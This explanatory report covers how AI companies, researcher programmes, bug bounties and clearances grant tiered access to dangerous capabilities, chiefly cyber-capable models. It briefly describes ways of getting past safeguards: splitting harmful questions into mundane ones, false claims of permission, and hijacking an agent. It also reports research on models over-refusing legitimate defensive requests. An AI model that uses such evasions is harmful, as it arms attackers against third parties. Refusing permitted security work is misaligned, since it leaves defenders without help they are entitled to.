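# Provisional Access: How AI Companies, Researcher Programmes, Bug Bounties and Security Clearances Grant Access Before Trust Is Established

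## What is provisional access, and why grant it before trust is settled?

An organisation grants provisional access when it gives someone limited access to something dangerous before it has finished deciding whether to trust them, or while it is still testing that decision. AI companies, programmes for outside researchers, firms that pay hackers to report flaws, and governments that issue security clearances all use it, and all need help from people they do not yet know.

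A security tester unknown to the AI company Anthropic might ask for a version of its model, Claude, that will write exploits, which are working code that uses a software flaw to break into a system. The tester says they want to check that a flaw is real before reporting it, which may well be true. Anthropic's general models block most such requests because, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains, the skills that let a security team find and fix a flaw also let an attacker exploit it. Anthropic can refuse, grant access, or ask the tester to wait while it checks.

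Refusing access can interrupt legitimate work, and people may finish that work with another tool anyway. In November 2026 a developer who blogs as techtipsy asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for easy security problems in techtipsy's own product. According to techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the agent found one flaw with a one-line fix before the safeguards halted the job. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, reports that the developer finished with GLM 5.3, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are openly available. This is one person's story, but attackers can also switch to an open model, where Anthropic can't see what they do.

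The harm from admitting the wrong person depends on how much the restricted version adds. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* reports that in an internal OpenAI evaluation, the restricted model completed 95 percent of advanced cybersecurity requests, while the standard model completed 1.5 percent. Much of that gap presumably comes from refusals rather than lack of skill, since OpenAI deliberately made the restricted model more permissive, but an attacker would benefit from the access either way.

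Waiting to grant access is risky because flaws stay open in the meantime and criminals, as techtipsy complains, do not have to apply to anyone. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for applicants, sets a target of two days for the lowest level of access and two weeks for the next, and warns that high demand is stretching the longer reviews.

In practice, Anthropic offers the tester more limited access. An individual can apply for a level meant for defensive work, but only organisations can enter the level that covers exploit development.

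### The basic terms

The tester wants access to a capability-gated resource, meaning a model, system, dataset or secret that someone restricts because using it gives a person the power to do serious harm. A paywalled newspaper does not qualify, because a reader who gets past the paywall costs the publisher a subscription but endangers nobody.

A tier is a level of access with its own entry requirements and limits. Tiers can differ in the kind of access they give, as well as the amount. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) gives the example of a company that shares a model's weights with a government safety institute, lets trusted researchers train the model further through an interface, and gives the public a chat window. Promotion, or escalation of access, is a move to a higher tier. Revocation is the withdrawal of access.

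How much revoking access achieves depends on where the resource is kept. In *Structured access*, Shevlane (2022) argued for letting people use AI systems at arm's length, ideally through the developer's cloud service, instead of giving them copies. A company that does this can stop further use by closing an account at any time. But it cannot take back an exploit its model has already written, just as a government cannot make someone forget a secret they have read.

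### Interim access, probation and the permanent lower tier

People often run together three arrangements that can look identical from the outside, with the same tier and the same limits.

Interim access lasts until a pending review ends in a decision. The holder works while the reviewer checks records, references and documents. Unless there is an obvious breach, how the holder uses the access need not affect the decision. The clearest example is an interim security clearance, which lets a new employee handle some classified material while investigators check the employee's past.

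During probation, the holder's conduct is evidence for or against giving them fuller access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI developers check a user's past queries for a record of safe use before giving them access to a model with dual-use capabilities, which can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Ordinary use of the product would then become a probation, possibly without the user knowing.

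A permanent lower tier is not provisional, because nobody is deciding whether to extend the access and good conduct doesn't earn more of it. For example, an independent researcher on Anthropic's defensive tier already has the most access an individual can get there.

Real programmes don't fit neatly into these categories. If a testing firm applies for Anthropic's exploit-writing tier and qualifies for the defensive tier, it receives defensive access while the review continues. This resembles interim access, except that the firm keeps the defensive tier even if Anthropic rejects its application for the higher one.

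The distinction matters most when the holder is a patient attacker, someone who behaves well on probation in order to misuse the access that follows. Good behaviour brings the attacker closer to that access on probation, but gains nothing in a permanent lower tier. During an interim period, the attacker instead has an incentive to act before investigators find the damaging record.

### The dials

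*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving cyber defenders better AI tools than attackers have, groups the technical controls under identity, model capability and monitoring. Comparing AI with other fields is easier if these controls are split into six settings that a designer can adjust more or less independently.

- Who gets in. Vetting means checking who an applicant is, what they have done and why they want access, and it runs from a photo of a passport to background checks on named staff. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, puts a commercial identity check at under two dollars a user and expects it mainly to deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators. That is a sensibly modest expectation, since a passport is no evidence of what its owner intends.
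- What they can reach. In a sample scheme from *Asymmetry by Design*, the middle tier can produce a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real, but cannot get a detailed plan for attacking a particular target. With AI models this dial often takes the form of reduced safeguards, a setting in which the model refuses or blocks fewer dual-use requests from approved users.
- How much. A designer can cap the number of requests, the computing power behind each answer or the number of people on an account. Such caps are blunt, because they slow a hospital's defenders as much as an intruder.
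- For how long. A grant can expire on a date, or when a job is done, such as finding and patching the flaws in one software component. Shah and colleagues, writing about staff who handle a model's weights, want access to go only to those who need it and only for as long as they need it. Security engineers call this least privilege.
- Under what observation. The controller can log activity, run automated checks or have people read flagged exchanges. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that its more permissive models may come with limits where the company has little view of their use, for instance where a customer's agreement stops it from retaining data. Security firms have decent reasons to resist being watched, since their prompts can contain a client's secrets and weak points.
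- How quickly access can end. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Closing the account takes a moment, but noticing the activity may take much longer.

Tightening one restriction can make it possible to loosen another. Under the strictest scheme in *Asymmetry by Design*, the owner of a very capable model, perhaps a government, gives almost nobody access to it and instead runs simulated attacks on behalf of other organisations. A water utility that could never protect the model from theft might still learn where its own network is weak.

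Identity checks make a bad grant less likely, and logs make misuse easier to trace, but neither limits the most harm a holder could do before access expires or is revoked (the loss bound). Logs, for example, don't limit the harm done before someone reads them.

### The two errors

A gatekeeper can admit a bad actor or refuse a good one. Both mistakes are hard to avoid because it is often unclear from a request which kind of person sent it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone about to patch a program or from someone about to attack it. Wybitul gives an example from biology. A vaccine researcher needs to know which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise, and so does a person who wants to alter a virus so that it escapes the immune system. Wybitul calls wrongly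 refusing a request an over-refusal and wrongly granting one an under-refusal, and adds that attackers can break a plainly harmful question into a series of mundane ones.

Asking people to explain their requests is of limited help, because the explanation is only more text. For *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues collected 2,390 legitimate requests that student teams had made to AI models while defending live systems from professional attackers at a cyber defence competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 percent of the requests, including by giving evasive or watered-down answers. They refused 21.8 percent of the requests in which students mentioned that they had permission or were on the defending team, compared with 11.6 percent of the others.

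Students may have said they had permission mostly when they wanted something alarming, which could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. When the researchers reworded the refused requests to remove these claims, the refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. They suspect that the models had learned to treat a claim of authority as a trick, since attackers make the same claim. Newer models may react differently. The data also contain no attackers, so they measure only mistaken refusals and not how much misuse the same caution would have prevented.

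Gatekeepers therefore consider the person as well as the request. Wybitul proposes that AI companies sort sensitive answers into categories and tie each category to a credential, such as a biosafety certificate for high-risk virology. A credential that is hard to fake could reduce both errors because it gives the gatekeeper new information, whereas making a rule stricter or looser only reduces one error by increasing the other. Wybitul has not tested this framework, and credentials leave some doubt in any case. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for the company's restricted cyber models, says that the extra checks on identity and intended use will not stop all misuse.

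Provisional access lets a gatekeeper act while doubt about an applicant remains. It can make sense when full access does not, because limits can reduce the potential harm by more than they reduce the benefit. Let *p* be the chance that an applicant is malicious, *B* the benefit if an honest applicant gets full access, and *H* the harm if a malicious one does. Full access is worth granting only if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pH*. If one applicant in a hundred is malicious and the harm is a thousand times the benefit, the expected benefit is 0.99*B* and the expected harm is 10*B*, so the gatekeeper should refuse full access even though 99% of applicants are honest. If limits halve the benefit but reduce the harm by 99%, the expected benefit falls to about 0.5*B* and the expected harm to 0.1*B*, so limited access is worth granting.

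These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a general condition. Limits have to reduce harm much more than they reduce usefulness, which they can't do when seeing the resource once is enough to cause all the harm.

In practice, *p* and *H* are guesses, and careful people guess differently. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals who passed its checks, while Anthropic, facing much the same problem, was letting only about 40 organisations use Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for wide release. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, about the programme that gave those organisations access, argues that, to the company's knowledge, no AI developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* raises the opposite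 worry, that fifty companies, however well chosen, cannot replace the expertise of the whole research community. Anthropic has since opened its defensive tier, including Mythos models, to individuals.

### Four domains

AI companies restrict the capability itself. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes a current example, a model trained to find flaws and confirm that they are exploitable. If a company grants access to an attacker, the attacker can use the capability against third parties who had no say in the decision.

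Programmes for outside researchers protect unreleased systems, internal safeguards and sensitive data. For example, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers received early versions of the filters that catch attempts to trick its models. A poor decision to grant access can leak a defence's weak points before anyone has fixed them, or expose the people whose records are in a dataset.

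Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws in a company's systems, which protects both the systems and the customers who depend on them. Willison (2026) describes a ChatGPT flaw that let a shared link expose the private data of any signed-in user who opened it. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid a $5,000 reward. A dishonest bug hunter can use or sell such a flaw, and the company may find out only from the damage.

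Security clearances protect a state's classified information, along with the sources and methods behind it. Granting one to the wrong person can lead to a disclosure that gets people killed or ruins years of intelligence work, and cancelling the clearance afterwards does not make the information secret again.

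## How do AI companies grade access to their models?

Anyone with a payment card can usually start sending requests to an AI company's models through its API, the interface that lets other software use them. The account's usage tier limits how many requests it can send and how much it can spend. Special programmes for cybersecurity work control which tasks the model will do, and reaching the highest usage tier doesn't help a customer get into them.

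### Usage tiers

OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes three paid tiers, Build, Launch and Grow. OpenAI moves an organisation up automatically once its total credit purchases pass a threshold. Respan, a software vendor, gives the thresholds as $5 for Build and $100 for Launch, with monthly limits of $500 and $5,000 respectively. Time used to count as well. In reply to Oleksii's OpenAI forum post, *Request for Tier 5 API Access for Load Testing and Production Deployment*, another user said that an account needed more than $1,000 in deposits and at least 30 days since its first payment to reach what was then the top tier.

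Anthropic's *Rate limits* explains that the company places organisations in tiers automatically, according to "usage history and account standing". New customers may start in an Evaluation tier with low limits. Above it, the Start, Build and Scale tiers have monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000, and the largest customers negotiate their own terms. Customers can't move up by making a deposit or purchase, according to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, but they can ask for higher limits once they use at least half of their current limits.

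Anthropic describes the low starting limits as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. It also uses limits to prevent accidental overspending and share its computing power fairly. Anthropic puts organisations with a linked Team subscription in at least the Build tier so that their monthly $500 credit fits under the cap.

The tiers are a weak restraint on dangerous use, though. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for wide release and priced it at $125 per million output tokens in *Project Glasswing* (2026). A token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of a word. If the public could have bought access at that price, a customer on the Start tier, which has a $500 monthly cap, could have bought up to four million tokens a month, or roughly three million words, far more than it takes to write an exploit. Moving up the tiers is a kind of probation, since customers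 advance through their conduct, but that mostly means using the service and paying for it, which a patient attacker can do.

Verifying an organisation links the account to a legal identity. A business that applies to one of Anthropic's special programmes gives its legal name, address and registration number. An individual shows a passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Each approval covers one Anthropic organisation, so a company with several has to apply for each. These checks make it harder for someone to come back under a new name after losing access, though in many countries registering a company is quick and cheap.

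### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's first scheme for its strongest cyber models limited access to selected organisations. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, and the partners were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code.

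In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to its restricted cybersecurity AI programme, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. This brought the total to roughly 200 (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). Each new member first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic said that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

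That measures how much a partner has to protect, which is a sensible way to find the applicants for whom access would do the most good. It doesn't establish whether the engineers who will use the model are trustworthy. Anthropic could rely on the partners' reputations and security departments for that. But it could not have chosen everyone individually, since it estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

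The list depended on the US government as well as Anthropic's judgement. In June 2026 the government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and to its public counterpart, Fable 5. By August Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 again.

Anthropic was also looking for ways to spread the benefits without letting more people prompt the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when a user has direct access and can steer the model towards harm. Anthropic therefore let business customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a codebase and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. It also began working with security firms to build the model into their tools.

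Someone using such a tool cannot ask for an exploit. The argument is stronger for patches than for the list of flaws, because a precise description of an unpatched flaw is useful to an attacker, and plenty of important code is public. Anthropic intends the scans for code that the customer owns, so the risk of misuse depends largely on how well it can verify ownership.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had reduced safeguards for vetted security teams only on the less cyber-capable Opus and Sonnet models. According to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. It measures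 how many flaws were found, not how many were fixed, and Anthropic had already said in June that checking, reporting and patching had become the bottleneck.

### Anthropic's three tiers

The merged programme offers the same models, including Mythos 5.2, in every tier, but what they will help with varies by tier. Defense Access covers work such as responding to intrusions, analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds attacks carried out with the system owner's permission, including penetration testing and exploit development. Specialized Access is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

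An individual with a paid plan can get Defense Access by proving their identity, describing their security work and accepting the terms. Organisations must also declare that they use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Anthropic sets no default limit on the number of users, and access on its Team plans covers everyone in the organisation.

Red Team Access is for organisations only, with up to 75 users, all of them on the team named in the application. The organisation declares a longer list of security controls, including background checks, company-controlled devices and restrictions on outgoing network traffic. Then it has to document its record, and what it must show depends on what it is:

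- A company's in-house team proves that the company has a real security programme, for instance with a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It names its lead, confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and adds professional certificates, public research or a redacted test report.
- A testing firm needs one item in its own name, such as accreditation from the industry body CREST or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws.
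- A smaller firm with no such item needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of client work from the past 12 months.

The single CVE credit looks like the least reliable qualification on the list. AI has made flaws much easier to find, so a credit is weaker evidence that a firm is established than it was a few years ago, and a firm with Defense Access could use Claude to help earn one. But Anthropic warns that matching a description on the list doesn't guarantee approval, so a reviewer can still reject a firm with little other evidence.

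Specialized Access allows up to 25 users. Applicants must show that they have authority to test such systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government, whose criteria are not public. Former Glasswing members move into this tier without having to seek approval again for current models, so the most permissive tier opened with members whom Anthropic had chosen under older rules.

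Some organisations may fail to qualify for access for reasons unrelated to their skill or honesty. Anthropic considers whether someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access. It also takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because these organisations are more likely to pass capabilities on or repurpose them.

Anthropic aims to review applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, but sets no target for Specialized Access. During the review, applicants can use any lower tier they qualify for. A testing firm, for example, can be analysing malware with a Mythos model within days, and only its offensive work has to wait. If Anthropic turns the firm down for Red Team Access, the firm can reapply after seven days.

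This is a cautious form of provisional access. A firm must meet all the requirements of the lower tier before it gets anything, so Anthropic never grants a capability before finishing the relevant check. Anthropic asks for certificates, registrations and past work, but not for a spotless record on the lower tier, so the wait doesn't serve as a probation. Good conduct doesn't visibly earn a firm more access, though a firm can lose its access for bad conduct.

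#### Keys, records and clients

An API key works like a password that a program sends with each request. Anyone who copies an approved customer's key gets that customer's tier of access without passing any checks. For now, Defense Access customers may use keys that expire within seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will accept no API keys in that tier and will also require phishing-resistant authentication, a login that a fake website can't capture and reuse. Customers in the two higher tiers already have to turn keys off in Anthropic's developer console.

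Programs will have to identify themselves in another way. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) describes the recommended replacement, which issues short-lived credentials that work only for a limited purpose. A copied credential soon expires, but a thief who controls the approved machine can presumably keep requesting new ones.

The console enforces some of these rules automatically. A workspace, the part of an account to which an administrator assigns a tier, stays inactive until it meets the requirements. If an organisation exceeds its cap on users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. Other requirements depend more on the organisation's honesty, such as its attestation that it runs background checks.

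Anthropic requires data retention from programme participants so that it can watch for misuse, and by default its staff may review exchanges that automated systems flag. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use the programme for internal work without retention. Others that want to avoid retention will have to wait for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). Eligible customers will store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. These arrangements protect clients' secrets, but where nobody at Anthropic can read the exchanges, the company has to rely more on automated monitoring and the customer's vigilance.

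Approval covers only internal use by default, meaning work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, along with bug bounty research it does independently. Work for clients needs a separate approval for each service or product. Anthropic accepts managed services, in which the firm's staff run the model and review the work before giving it to the client. It also accepts defensive products whose users can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model, which would give unvetted people access through an approved firm. The rule is awkward for penetration testing firms, since most of their work is for clients. Even with Red Team Access, such a firm needs another approval before using the model on a client's network. The target time for that approval is about a week.

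### OpenAI's route to Daybreak

OpenAI offered broader access from the start. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot based on identity checks, with an invitation-only programme for researchers and teams who needed more permissive models. In April it extended the pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added tiers, the highest of which gave access to a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, that could analyse compiled software for flaws without the source code.

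The company wanted clear criteria and automated checks to replace manual decisions as far as possible, and did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It still restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber at first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the most concrete example of how the access levels differ. The example uses a published flaw in React Server Components, a piece of web software. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit for the flaw, while the same model with Trusted Access wrote one and included instructions for running it. When asked to try the exploit on a live server, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access offered a defensive check instead, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built an attack for live targets and tested it successfully on a local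 machine.

OpenAI chose these examples, so they show where it meant to draw the lines, not how reliably the models stay within them. The request about the live server named a domain but offered no evidence of permission to attack it, and the most permissive model still built the attack. At that level of access, OpenAI relies on its vetting and trusts the customer to have permission.

GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable. The restriction on it was therefore somewhat fragile, because anyone who got around GPT-5.5's refusals would have had much the same help without applying. Anthropic has a similar problem, because it describes Fable 5 as a way to make its Mythos-class model broadly available while blocking dual-use cyber work. Its access tiers therefore also depend on the safeguards on its public model.

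The current version of the programme is part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of cybersecurity products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches, and individuals, companies and governments can apply. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. OpenAI offers it only to approved businesses, with exceptions for a few individuals.

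The tiers differ in which models become more permissive. Blue reduces refusals on models up to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Only Red reduces the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, so Blue customers get the same safeguards there as the general public. GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models are more permissive for a Blue user only if the user's organisation also has Red. Two analysts with Blue access could therefore face different safeguards on these models because they work for different organisations.

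Red also gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval, and OpenAI checks the organisation's security setup before enabling it. API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from an approved list of internet addresses, so a stolen key would not work from any other address.

OpenAI leaves reduced refusals off by default, even for approved customers. An administrator has to enable them for particular people or projects, and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user then has to turn them on as well. Computer administrators often follow a similar rule, turning on full privileges only for tasks that need them. The precaution takes little effort and keeps an employee who is only fixing a website from using the permissive setting by accident. It does little against an intruder who has taken over the employee's account, because the intruder can turn the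 setting on too.

### The two programmes side by side

| | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI: Daybreak Trusted Access |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Defense, Red Team, Specialized | Blue and Red, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Main difference between tiers | Which tasks the models help with | Which models have reduced refusals |
| Individuals | Defense only | Blue only, with a few exceptions |
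| Evidence for offensive work | Published list of documents and security controls | Information about the organisation, its skills and its planned work, as OpenAI requests |
| Users | No default cap for Defense, 75 for Red Team, 25 for Specialized | Administrators choose the people and projects |
| After approval | Automatic on individual and Team plans; administrators assign it elsewhere | Off until an administrator enables it and, in Codex, the user turns it on |
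| Data retention | Required, with exemptions | Approval doesn't include zero retention, which is a separate arrangement |
| Work for customers | Separate approval for each service or product | Not allowed; OpenAI has a separate partner programme |
| Target for a decision | Two days for Defense, two weeks for Red Team, none for Specialized | None given |

Anthropic and OpenAI differ most in what they offer unaffiliated researchers. At Anthropic, a bug hunter working alone can use Mythos 5.2, the newest model in the programme, for defensive tasks. OpenAI reduces refusals for the same person only on older models. Anthropic's design keeps independent defenders up to date but depends heavily on its safeguards distinguishing defence from offence, and the company admits that they still block some permitted work. OpenAI's design depends less on that distinction for its newest models, but companies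 get reduced refusals on newer models than individuals do. Which design is safer depends on how often each company's safeguards let through an offensive request that looks defensive.

Anthropic's published list also lets applicants see roughly where they stand before applying, although a dishonest applicant can use it to learn what to forge. OpenAI names broader factors, including the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This factor is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's hope in April for clear, objective criteria, because it makes it easy for reviewers to favour organisations they have heard of. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result, with companies that sell AI models now helping to decide which defenders can use the best tools. OpenAI's formal position is that no contract or purchase guarantees access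 to Daybreak.

Both companies also sell through other firms' clouds, which complicates the checks. Google, a Glasswing partner, also hosts Claude for its cloud customers. A customer who wants Anthropic's special access through Google's Agent Platform must link each project to Anthropic's portal and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for every model and location. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support the human review of flagged exchanges that Anthropic normally requires, so only customers with a retention exemption can take part there. In each case Anthropic decides who gets access, but it needs the host's cooperation to see how they use it.

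### Should a verified identity decide what a model answers?

Wybitul's 2025 proposal to tie each category of sensitive answers to a credential came before all of these programmes. Its appeal is that most people would never notice it, since Wybitul estimates that only 0.85 percent of queries would meet any friction.

An average of 0.85 percent is small, about one query in 118, so someone who sent 20 a day would meet a check roughly every six days. But dual-use questions aren't spread evenly across users. If 2 percent of users sent all of them, and every user sent the same number of queries overall, those users would meet friction on about 42 percent of their queries. In the study by Campbell and colleagues, students defending live systems had about 12 percent of their legitimate requests refused. Refusals are a different kind of friction, but the result shows how a burden that is small across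 all users can be heavy for the profession that most needs the answers.

The share also depends on how accurately a system can sort the answers. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless remainder, the number of affected queries would more than double. But a person who has verified once might not have to do so again, in which case counting affected queries overstates the inconvenience. The number of people who have to verify, and how many of them give up, would be more informative.

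Anthropic and OpenAI have in effect adopted part of the proposal. Both make a model's answers depend on who is asking, and Anthropic accepts professional certificates as evidence. However, they haven't tried to attach a credential to each type of answer, and most of their requirements go well beyond a simple identity check. At Anthropic, a photo ID and a description of the work are enough only for individuals at the lowest level of access. For offensive work it requires an organisation with a track record and a secure network, which suggests it doesn't think a name and a certificate are enough to make an exploit writer safe.

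Credentials also can't show whether an attack is lawful, because they describe the tester and lawfulness depends on the target. A certified tester may break into a client's server with written permission, but may be committing a crime by doing the same to another company's server without it. In OpenAI's React example, the two requests involved the same exploit and differed only in where it would run, so no certificate could have settled whether the second was acceptable. Anthropic does ask red teams to confirm that someone with authority approves every test in advance, but the confirmation comes from the applicant. A stronger check might let system owners register consent, which the AI company could compare with the target of each request. That would be slow to build and wouldn't help with exploits that users take away and run elsewhere.

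So Wybitul is probably right that verifying identity lets a company give better answers to honest users, but the title's claim that access controls "will solve" the dual-use dilemma is too strong. Comparing misuse rates among verified customers and similar customers before verification would help show how much these controls reduce misuse, but neither company's description of its programme includes those figures.

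Biology would be a harder test of graded access. Anthropic's cyber programme changes only its cyber safeguards, and those for biological research still apply in every tier. Even an organisation that has gone through a joint review with the US government to test a power grid faces the same biology safeguards. This is consistent with Wybitul's scheme, since skill in breaking into networks is no reason to trust someone with a pathogen, but it means the programme gives the vaccine researcher in Wybitul's example no extra access.

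A biology tier could copy the structure of the cyber programmes more easily than the evidence they use to assess applicants. Software security has a public catalogue of flaws with the finders' names, established tests for individuals and accreditation for firms. A biology programme would need to rely on other evidence, such as Wybitul's biosafety certificates or the approval of a laboratory that already supervises its staff. It would also be harder to give people finished outputs instead of the model, because a security team can often use a patch without seeing the exploit, but a vaccine researcher may need the details about immune escape that make the answer dangerous.

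## How do outside researchers get access to restricted systems and data?

Researchers who study how a model fails often need a different kind of access from the customer tiers, including the cyber tiers that penetration testers use for their work. Someone testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison has to try to get the recipe, which ordinary customers agree not to do. If the attempt works, the researcher also needs to be free to publish that fact, even if the company would rather they didn't.

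Researchers may also need to see more than the model's answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides what outside testers need into access to the model, information about it and time to evaluate it. If a tester asks the public version of a model a dangerous question and gets a poor answer, the model may lack the knowledge, or its safeguards may be hiding it. A version without safeguards would help show which is true, but only if the tester has it long enough to run proper tests.

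Social media researchers have a similar problem with data. Public posts don't show whether a platform's software promoted them, to whom, or whether users reported them. The platform has those records, but they describe the private behaviour of millions of people, so it can't simply publish them.

### Company programmes

The AI companies' own researcher programmes mostly offer money and help. OpenAI gives up to $1,000 in API credits to researchers at universities, research organisations and nonprofits. According to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, OpenAI reviews applications four times a year and checks that the proposal fits its priorities and that the applicant and institution are genuine. The credits expire after a year and work only on models that are already public, so the programme discounts ordinary access.

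OpenAI invites research proposals on how people could misuse its models and how well the models withstand hostile inputs, but researchers who do this work must still follow its usage policies. Those who think OpenAI has suspended them by mistake can appeal through its help centre.

OpenAI made a much larger offer in July 2026, of free ChatGPT access for 100,000 academics. According to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026), the offer was aimed at researchers in mathematics and the sciences rather than those who study AI, many of whom want models' weights and training data. OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting the weights helps prevent misuse. Researchers reply that limited access makes it harder to evaluate models independently and to reproduce results. The companies' worry is reasonable, since they cannot take back a copy of the weights once it is released,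 but misuse is a weaker reason for withholding information about how they trained a model.

Anthropic funds and mentors fellows who work on its priority questions in AI safety. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65 percent have published work from their fellowship. Because Anthropic chooses both the fellows and the broad questions, the publication rate can't show how the company would treat an outsider with an unwelcome finding.

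### Early access for government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, get much deeper access. They test AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards under voluntary arrangements with the developers. Their staff often get an early version of a model, so the developer can fix what they find before release.

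CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings. That month it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on renegotiated terms that reflect the Trump administration's AI policy.

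The law firm Burges Salmon gives examples of what such access can achieve. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that acts on a user's behalf. Under certain conditions, they let an attacker control the agent remotely and impersonate the user. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. AISI tested the biological safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. It used versions of the models that don't refuse requests, and it read the automated safety monitor's reasoning. That reasoning, which ordinary users can't see, may help a tester understand why an attack failed and try a better one.

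Early access also lets a government publish its findings while they are still useful. AISI was the only government organisation outside the US to receive Mythos for safety testing in April 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. But results from classified tests may never become public, so outsiders may have little to examine even when an institute has excellent access.

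AISI could not rely on its access to new models. In July Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving the institute their recent core models before release. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* notes that Britain had not announced a plan to make this compulsory, although Narayan said legislation could eventually play a part. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that similar US organisations did get it.

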